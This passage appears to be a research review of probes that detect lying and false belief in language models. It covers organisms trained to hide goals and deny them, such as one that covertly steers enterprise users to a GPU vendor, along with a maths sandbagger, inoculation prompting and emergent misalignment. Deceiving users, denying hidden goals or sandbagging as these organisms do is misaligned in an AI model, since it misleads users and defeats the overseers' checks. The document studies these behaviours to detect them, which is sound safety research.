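The table shows how well the probe separated denials of an organism's own hidden goal from honest denials of other goals. The procedure was the same as for the maths sandbagger (without the reasoning, and with a follow-up question). Self-report measures how strongly the model favours "No" over "Yes" when asked "Did you respond truthfully?" The last column is the share of lies the axial probe caught while wrongly flagging at most 2% of honest denials.

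| Organism | Axial probe | Simple linear probes | Self-report | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 0.997 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Gender Secret, male | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Gender Secret, female | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 48% |
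| Maths sandbagger | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 5% |

The axial probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. A high AUROC did not always make the probe useful, since it caught only 45 of the self-promoting model's 261 lies at the 2% cutoff. The sandbagger is the organism whose belief is in dispute.

Probe size made little difference here, with a median AUROC of 0.91 for the axial probe and 0.90 for the simple linear probes. Self-report also had a median of 0.91. On both gender organisms, the model's tendency towards "No" indicated lying better than the axial probe did. So most of these organisms contain information about the lie, and a follow-up question elicits much of it.

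Size mattered more when Hollinsworth and colleagues left the reasoning in and scored the denial itself, without a follow-up. On the seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues, the axial probe then had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the "did you lie?" probe in the original study. Single-layer linear probes scored 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. The team calculated that the probe's design accounts for at least 0.09 of the 0.19 gap and perhaps all of it. The two studies also differ in training data, questions and honest examples, and the team did not separate their effects.

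These results weaken the case that distillation hides a lie from probes. On the trained gender organisms, the axial probe reached 0.95 with the reasoning included, at least as high as the "did you lie?" probe's score on the prompted versions. The study shows that a good probe can detect many distilled lies. But the published comparison has no axial scores for prompted versions of these organisms, so it doesn't show whether the probe detects distilled and prompted lies for the same reason.

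### One line of context in Bird Labs

When a model's lies deny one goal and its honest answers deny another, the two sets of answers differ in subject as well as honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues built their eighth organism, Bird Labs, so that the same denial could be a lie in one context and true in another.

Bird Labs is a fictional company that rents out GPUs, the chips used to train AI models. The organism's system prompt ends with a line identifying the user as an enterprise or free customer. With enterprise customers, the organism steers users who ask about GPUs towards Bird Labs and denies doing so. With free customers, it should behave like the original model.

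The team made it by a more direct form of prompt distillation. The teacher was the base model with a prompt describing the hidden goal for enterprise customers, and with no such text for free ones. Instead of copying sampled answers, the student learned to match the teacher's full output probabilities at every token, including those in the reasoning. The two tiers came apart almost completely:

| Behaviour on held-out questions | Enterprise | Free |
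|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs when asked about GPUs | 158 of 159 | 0 of 159 |
| Denies the goal | 92 of 92 | 90 of 90 |
| Reveals the goal when given a password | 99 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The axial probe separated the denials from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997 when they were lies and 0.745 when they were true. At the cutoff set for enterprise customers, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 2% of the true denials.

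This result is unusually well controlled. The weights are the same in both tiers, so drift cannot explain the difference. The word "enterprise" cannot explain it either, because the honest denials used for comparison within each tier come with the same line of context. Another of the team's comparisons, which reached 0.995, does not rule out drift, because it set one organism's lie against another organism's true denial of the same goal, and the two organisms have different weights.

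A probe that responded only to lies would have scored 0.5 in the free tier. The score of 0.745 means that a true denial of the Bird Labs goal scores higher than another honest denial about three times in four. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the averages are 0.9 standard deviations apart in the free tier and 3.9 in the enterprise tier. The subject of the question may account for the free-tier gap, and so for about a quarter of the enterprise-tier gap. Some of the hidden goal may also leak into the free tier. In the one case where a free customer's password worked, the organism recited its Bird Labs instructions.

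The 0.745 also affects how to interpret the other organisms, whose goals are never switched off. If subject matter alone can produce an AUROC of about 0.75, then 0.81 and 0.83 on the gender organisms are less impressive, though the effect could be much larger or smaller for questions about gender. Scoring the base model's truthful answers to the same questions would give each organism its own baseline.

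Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier line activates a persona that "believes" it has no hidden goal. The result would fit equally well if training had stored an instruction that the enterprise line retrieves. Some of the organism's reasoning favours the second explanation. When asked whether it promotes a company, it describes the question as a test of its "prompt instructions". But the team trained the organism to switch behaviour with the tier and to match a prompted model, so its behaviour doesn't show what other kinds of lie training produce.

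Researchers could run a more direct test with the same materials by putting the teacher's full prompt in front of the base model, asking the same questions and scoring the denials with the same probe. They could then compare a prompted lie, a distilled lie and a true denial that differ in little else.

### Leaving the instruction in during training

Inoculation prompting reverses the order of prompt distillation by keeping the instruction in the context during training and removing it afterwards. The aim is to stop the model from learning the behaviour as a general habit. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English once that line was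 removed, but often still used capitals.

This is probably because the instruction leaves the model with less to learn. In the earlier example, the base model gave the lie "London" a probability of 0.01, so the gradient on that answer had size 0.99. If an instruction to lie raises the probability to 0.9, the gradient shrinks to 0.1, and training changes the weights less.

A second paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025), published at about the same time, supports this explanation. In one of its toy experiments, the prompt elicited more of a trait than the training data contained, so the theory predicted that training would weaken the trait.

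The meaning of the instruction matters during training. Tan and colleagues tested prompts meant to keep a model trained on insecure code from becoming broadly misaligned. A prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, as did one that called the model malicious and evil. A placebo prompt that closely resembled the first but didn't mention errors failed to prevent the misalignment.

They also tested whether an association learned in training can replace a written instruction. They first taught a small Qwen model to answer in Spanish when its prompt was "You are Bob." and in capitals when it was "You are Alice." They then trained it on capitalised Spanish answers with one of these lines in the prompt. "You are Bob." worked about as well as an explicit line about speaking Spanish, although it does not mention the language. The association in the weights had served as an instruction,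 as the stored-instruction account requires. "You are Alice." had a much weaker effect than the explicit line about capitals, so the substitution is not reliable.

After training, the meaning of a prompt matters less. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You write secure code" could bring back misalignment in an inoculated model trained on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* confirmed that prompts with the opposite meaning to the training prompt can act as triggers, and one of its training sets consisted of obvious lies. Training on the model's own answers, or on answers with reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the training prompts contained an invented token. Negating the prompt often still produced the bad behaviour, though the strength of this effect varied greatly between seeds.

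This result comes closest to testing a contrary instruction, and it counts against the simplest form of the stored-instruction account. A model that followed the meaning of a stored instruction should not misbehave when the prompt says the opposite. The inoculated models respond more as if the form of the prompt were a cue. However, the evidence is indirect, because these models learned the behaviour with a prompt present, whereas a distilled liar learns without one, and because "You write secure code" is not an instruction to be honest.

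The effective prompts may be alike in the activations they produce. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on five sets of harmful advice, always with the line about a malicious, evil assistant. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with that line. The team then tried other prompts and measured, for each one, how close the model's activations just before answering were to their average during training.

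| Behaviour and model | Correlation with similarity of activations | Correlation with similarity of wording |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

Prompts revived more of the behaviour when they brought the model's activations closer to those during training, and similarity in wording predicted the behaviour less well. The team chose the layer with the highest correlation, which favoured the activation measure, but this is unlikely to explain the large gap between the two measures for capital letters. These correlations do not show that the shared activations cause the behaviour.

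The same measurement could be used on models distilled from a prompt to lie. Researchers could record how the prompt shifts the base model's activations, then check whether the distilled model shows the same shift without the prompt. A model distilled from an honest prompt of equal length would control for the effects of distillation itself. Nobody appears to have run this test on lies.

Another control for a lie-trained model, suggested by inoculation, is a second copy trained on the same false answers but with "Lie about landmarks" in every prompt. Unlike an honest twin, this copy trains on all the false answers, but it should still answer "Paris" once that instruction is removed. Its weights would probably move less than the liar's, for the same reason that an honest twin's do, so researchers would have to measure that difference.

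Studies need to report whether their lie-training data contained any instruction, role or label. For example, Pacchiardi and colleagues' "Assistant 2" lied in every training dialogue, so the label could have acted as an inoculation prompt and confined the lying to dialogues that use that name. A model trained on the same lies without the label might lie more widely, in which case the two models would not be interchangeable as the trained condition.

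## A graded comparison using historical personas

Most of the experiments so far apply one or two controls to one or two induction methods. In June 2026, Sturgeon and colleagues applied several controls to five methods, from a system prompt to heavy fine-tuning, mainly on Llama 3.3 70B. They studied false beliefs, which need not be lies. They asked whether a model playing Charles Darwin comes to represent Darwin's mistakes as true. If it does, it is sincere when it says that light travels through an invisible aether. Otherwise, the statement could be a lie or part of the role-play, and the study does not try to distinguish the two.

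### Mistakes that Darwin would have made

It is hard to say what an invented character should believe. Historical figures avoid this problem, because many things they believed have since proved false. Sturgeon and colleagues used 15 personas: ten real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist and a 1930s radio engineer. Claude wrote 120 statements of each kind for each persona. The examples below are for Darwin.

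| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison uses the top row. Both kinds of statement are false and cover similar topics, so they differ mainly in whether the persona would accept them.

| Method | What the model received | Persona prompt present during testing? |
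|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The character's identity, era, manner of speech and limits of knowledge | Yes |
| In-context examples | Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the name | No |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300 answers in character, written by Claude | Yes |
| Character training | Preference training on the character's voice and worldview, then fine-tuning on self-descriptions | Yes |
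| Emergent misalignment | Bad medical advice | No persona |

*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) developed the character-training method to shape an assistant's personality more effectively than a system prompt can. Trainers write a short "constitution" for the character and have another model answer questions following it. They then use DPO to train the assistant to prefer those answers to its own out-of-character ones.

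Emergent misalignment is the comparison condition. It shows how much narrow training can change a model's behavior without asking it to play a character. The Llama version gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions 6% of the time, up from 0%.

### Two tests of belief

The first test is a truth probe fitted on 800 true and 800 false statements. It uses the model's activations at the end of a statement in the user's turn, so it measures how the model represents a user's claim, which may differ from how the model represents its own claims. An appendix reports similar results with the statement in the model's turn.

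Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model and kept the original probe for the prompted models. They put all the scores on one scale, where 0 is a model's average for false statements and 1 is its average for true ones. For example, if false statements average −4 and true ones +6, a raw score of −1 becomes 0.3. The lift is the change in this calibrated score after training.

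The second test is behavioural. The researchers wrote a false claim into the model's reply and responded with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model judged whether the first one stood by the claim. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the first model a question whose answer depends on the claim and checked whether the model reasoned from the claim.

### Similar behaviour, different probe scores

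These are the headline results for Llama:

| Training | Probe lift | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character in 98.4% of its answers but usually gave up the character's false beliefs when challenged. The fine-tuned Darwin withdrew his claim about the aether while staying in the role, explaining that he was no physicist. Models defended their claims at similar rates after character training and emergent misalignment, but the reported lift was more than twice as large for emergent misalignment, a difference that defence rates alone would not have shown.

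However, the three lifts are calculated differently. The fine-tuning figure is a direct change from the base model. The character training figure is the change for falsehoods the persona would accept minus the change for those it would reject, measured at layer 30. It is 0.201 at layer 56, the layer used for the emergent misalignment figure. The 0.28 averages only the two categories that moved most, denial of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the 56% covers all 13 categories of statement. Averaging the published lifts over all 13 gives about 0.11.

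The results therefore don't establish that emergent misalignment changes the representation of truth more than character training does. The difference between fine-tuning and character training is better supported. On Qwen 3 8B, where the paper gives the same measure for both, the value is 0.047 for fine-tuning and 0.089 for character training.

Although the two defence rates are similar, the models also differ in which falsehoods they defend. According to Sturgeon and colleagues, persona models almost never defended falsehoods their character would have rejected. The emergently misaligned model often defended falsehoods of every kind, including simple errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", a category with a lift of only 0.01. The correlation between defence rate and lift across the categories was not statistically significant (0.47, p ≈ 0.10).

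Sturgeon and colleagues checked whether this model defended claims regardless of whether they were true. It did not, since it defended false claims 55% of the time and true ones 35% of the time, while the base model defended true claims more readily. But a model trained on bad medical advice may have learned to favour wrong answers, and would then keep false claims and abandon true ones whatever it believed.

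The low defence rate after fine-tuning may partly reflect Darwin's prompt, which describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, so backing down is in character. Character training penalises out-of-character answers, which could teach a model to defend what it has said. The question that depends on the claim is less affected by this problem, and the gap between the two methods on that question is smaller but still large, at 34.5% against 70.1%.

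The fine-tuning data may matter more than the method. All 15 personas answered the same 300 questions, so the questions could not target each character's mistaken beliefs. The three published examples for Darwin are about who he is, whether people can change and which smell brings back a memory. The lift of 0.05 therefore shows that learning a character's voice barely changes how the model represents the character's errors. It is weak evidence about a model trained directly on false answers, like the one that places the Eiffel Tower in London.

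### Biographical facts and neutral facts

A long prompt about the past might change probe scores without inducing any particular character, so Sturgeon and colleagues measured the "protection gap", which is how much less the scores fall for falsehoods the persona would accept than for those it would reject. With a system prompt, for instance, scores at layer 30 fell by 0.91 for accepted falsehoods and 1.88 for rejected ones, a gap of 0.97 on the probe's raw scale. Scores fell by 2.38 even for simple true statements, so a positive gap does not mean that the persona's beliefs came to look truer.

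As controls, the team replaced the 32 biographical examples with facts about the other personas, or with neutral facts of similar length.

| Content of the 32 examples | Gap on Llama | Gap on Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The persona's own life | 0.88 | 1.98 |
| Other personas' lives | 0.67 | −0.27 |
| Neutral facts, Wikipedia text | 0.36 | −0.16 |
| Neutral facts, written by GPT | 0.33 | −2.24 |

The main text's claim that the controls do not reproduce the effect holds for Qwen but not for Llama, where other people's biographies produced about three quarters of the effect. The appendix acknowledges this and suggests that biographical facts prime the model towards historical views, with the specific person adding a small boost. The Qwen result is also hard to interpret, because the two neutral controls differ from each other by more than the whole persona effect.

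The gap also doesn't vary with whether the model adopted the persona. On Llama, the gap was 0.88 with both 10 and 32 examples, although the share of answers in character doubled from 25% to 50%. With 32 examples, the gap was positive for all 15 personas, including obscure ones that the model never adopted.

These Llama figures come from layer 30, and according to the paper's limitations section, the truth probe falls to chance on chat-formatted text at layers 24 to 30. The gaps at layer 56 are more trustworthy, and they were positive for every persona under prompting and fine-tuning. The claim that a persona prompt spares the persona's beliefs therefore still holds, but on Llama it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to the persona.

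### Rotation of the truth direction

Sturgeon and colleagues retrained their probes in case training had rotated the truth direction, and found that it had in some models. After emergent misalignment, the cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58 on Llama, 0.49 on Qwen 3 8B and 0.35 on Qwen 2.5 14B. After persona fine-tuning on Llama, it was 0.97. They suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview.

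The comparison is uneven because the 0.97 comes from layer 30 and the 0.58 from layer 56. Elsewhere the paper reports cosines of 0.82 for fine-tuning and 0.40 for character training, so character training rotated the direction further than emergent misalignment did. Rotation therefore can't be what distinguishes emergent misalignment.

The team also tested whether the rotation had produced the lift. When they scored the emergently misaligned Llama model with the original probe and its original calibration, the lift for denial of atrocities rose from 0.29 to 0.48, so retraining the probe did not create this lift.

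The result for character training is much less stable. At layer 56 on Llama, the difference between accepted and rejected falsehoods depends on the probe and its scale:

| Probe | Calibration | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | Trained model | 0.201 |
| Original | Original model | 0.04 |
| Original | Trained model | 0.39 |

Calibration matters because training can change the distance between the average true and false scores. A raw difference of 1 counts as 0.1 if those averages are 10 apart, but as 0.25 if they are 4 apart. All three estimates of the shift are positive, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about ten.

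*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) appears to contradict the finding of rotation. The team made Llama 3.3 70B misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then added an "honesty" vector taken from the original model. Honesty on MASK rose from 46.2% to 79.4%, and they concluded that emergent misalignment does not rotate the honesty direction. But honesty and truth may have different directions, and the original vector could still work after a rotation. At a cosine of 0.58, a push along the old direction moves the activations along the new one by 58% of the push's length.

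### Runs with equal training budgets

The persona models trained on 300 examples, while the original recipe for emergent misalignment (EM) used 7,049, so the amount of training could explain the differences. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore trained an Ada Lovelace character and an EM model with the same settings and number of examples. Each cell gives the result for Lovelace, then for EM.

| Model and examples | Probe lift, Lovelace / EM | Claims defended, Lovelace / EM | Consistent later answers, Lovelace / EM |
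|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B, 4,000 | 0.07 / 0.03 | 10.0% / 40.8% | 31.7% / 65.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 4,000 | −0.03 / 0.18 | 1.7% / 49.2% | 31.7% / 90.0% |
| Qwen 3 8B, 7,049 | −0.05 / 0.29 | 10.0% / 32.5% | 20.8% / 79.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 7,049 | 0.17 / 0.44 | 3.3% / 45.8% | 25.8% / 90.8% |

Emergent misalignment led on both behavioural measures in every run. It also led on the probe in every run except Qwen with 4,000 examples, where both lifts were near zero. The number of examples therefore doesn't explain the behavioural difference. But the control covers only one persona and ordinary fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how character training would compare with the same number of examples.

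The lifts also seem noisy. With 7,049 examples, emergent misalignment gave a lift of 0.44 on Llama, compared with 0.28 for the same kind of statement in the main experiment. This 0.16 difference is about as large as the main gap between emergent misalignment and character training. Repeating the emergent misalignment runs would help most, because each of those figures comes from one trained model, while the persona averages come from 15.

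Even with equal budgets, the test questions also differ. The team tested Lovelace on outdated beliefs and the misaligned model on claims about atrocities. Testing both models on both sets of statements would separate the effect of training from that of the subject matter. An otherwise identical model trained on good medical advice would show how much of the increase comes from medical training in general.

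### The persona prompt and unequal behaviour

The fine-tuned and character-trained models kept their persona prompts during testing, so their results combine the effects of prompt and training. At layer 56 on Llama, the protection gap was 0.86 with the prompt alone and 0.93 with the prompt plus fine-tuning. If the errors are independent, the difference of 0.07 is about one standard error from zero. By this measure, fine-tuning added little or nothing to the prompt's effect.

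The persona prompt could also have hidden an effect of training, since the prompt alone lowered nearly every probe score. An appendix in the paper by Sturgeon and colleagues partly addresses this by comparing the original and fine-tuned models without the prompt. The average effect of fine-tuning was negative (−0.32), so there is no sign that training alone made the persona's false beliefs look truer.

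This objection doesn't affect the comparison between fine-tuning and character training, because both used a persona prompt. The comparison between character training and emergent misalignment is weaker, because only the character-trained model had such a prompt. Without it, that model might defend far fewer claims, as a model relying on a written instruction would. Testing every trained model with and without the prompt would show whether the prompt explains the difference.

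The conditions also differed in how fully the models adopted their personas. A judge rated, from 0 to 100, how well their answers to open-ended questions fitted the character's worldview. The average score was 59.0 with prompting, 86.8 with fine-tuning and 30.4 with 32 in-context examples. These conditions would fail any reasonable equivalence test, so differences between their probe results could reflect how strongly each method induced the persona.

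This inequality, however, strengthens the conclusion that a model can play a character much more fully without a matching change in how it represents the character's beliefs. Fine-tuning raised the worldview score by almost 28 points over prompting, while the protection gap at layer 56 barely changed.

### Truth or plausibility

A truth probe may partly measure how plausible a sentence sounds, and "The aether transmits light" sounds more plausible than most false statements. After fine-tuning, the falsehoods that the personas would accept averaged 0.43 on the calibrated scale. Fine-tuning had raised that average by only 0.05, so it must have started at about 0.38, well above the average false statement.

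Sturgeon and colleagues accept that the probe may track likelihood or coherence. They trained a second probe to distinguish falsehoods that a persona would accept from those it would reject. It was 95.2% accurate, but its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003). When they removed the second probe's direction from the activations of the character-trained models, 61% of the effect remained on Llama and 78% on Qwen. These checks make it unlikely that the truth probe simply detects what the persona would say, though removing one direction might not remove everything connected with a historical period.

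Sturgeon and colleagues also found that a statement's probe score predicted whether a persona model would defend it, and that the change in score did too. The statement's initial plausibility cannot explain the second result. But training could make a sentence more probable as text without making the model believe it. Researchers could check this by measuring the probability each model assigns to every statement before and after training, then comparing statements whose probabilities changed by the same amount.

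Other belief tests give mixed support. Slocum and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, found that both prompting and training on invented documents could lead standard truth probes to classify false claims as true. They also built harder probes by including some implanted facts in the probes' training set. These probes classified only the most plausible of the beliefs implanted with documents as true, so the standard probe in the persona study is the easier test to pass.

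Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, used a different method, which translates a model's activations into words and measures how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appear. These words appeared well above the baseline in the original Qwen3-8B when the prompt contained a false fact, but not in models trained on documents about that fact. This result supports the general contrast between prompting and deeper training without relying on a truth probe.

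If the probe tracked only how likely a sentence is, fine-tuning the model to speak as Darwin should have raised the scores of Darwin's beliefs, but the increase was near zero. The possibility that the probe responds to plausibility therefore casts less doubt on this result than on the large score increases, and on the claim that emergent misalignment changed what the model represents as true.

### Whether emergent misalignment changes belief

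A later study makes that claim harder to assess. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about maths, trivia, cooking and sport. After training, the model gave wrong answers, and a truth probe became worse at separating them from correct ones. Yet when the model had to choose between written options, it still assigned higher probabilities to the correct ones. A truth probe's results can therefore change even when the model retains the correct answer.

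The team then trained models on false versions of 12 recent facts. The more strongly a model's activations still favoured the true version, the more often it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, with a correlation of 0.96 on one of the two question sets. They also compared two sets of training answers. One came from a model told to assert the false fact and never admit it was false, and the other from a model given a coherent story in which the fact was true. Training on the second set produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts.

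On this evidence, misalignment is associated with saying things the model still represents as false, which is closer to lying than to sincere error. Sturgeon and colleagues, however, found that misaligned models represent some falsehoods as more true. Both findings could be right, because one study measured belief in the facts used in training and the other measured belief in unrelated historical claims. A small experiment could test whether the misaligned Llama model still prefers the true answers to multiple-choice questions about those historical claims.

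Emergent misalignment can also be a fragile comparison condition. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it is highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data, that an apparently rapid recovery was largely due to differences in response length, and that there is only limited evidence of stable internal signatures. However, Sturgeon and colleagues found the largest lifts in the same two categories in all three model families. A Qwen 2.5 14B model trained on insecure code also showed a lift of 0.23 for denial of atrocities, although only 1.3% of its answers were misaligned. The lift on these historical claims is therefore not limited to one model or to training on medical advice, even if its size is uncertain.

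### The missing reinforcement-learning condition

None of the five methods rewards a model for the outcome of its own answers, so the study can't show whether a model comes to believe a falsehood that it finds profitable through trial and error, as in Jayabahu's game.

Sutradhar and Roger included a reinforcement-learning stage in their work on implanted facts. They first trained one model on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by a tag stating its fact, so that the model would treat new facts in the tag as true. They then rewarded it for acting on a tagged fact without mentioning the tag, even in its reasoning. The model mentioned the tag less often after this, but its activations for tagged falsehoods resembled those for true statements both before and after the reward stage. Because the model already represented tagged falsehoods as true before it was rewarded,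 the experiment doesn't show how reward would affect a model that still represents a claim as false.

The team also rewarded the same behaviour that they used as their main measure of belief, and they point out that this makes the measure harder to trust. A graded comparison that adds a model trained by reward to lie would need belief tests that were not part of the reward.
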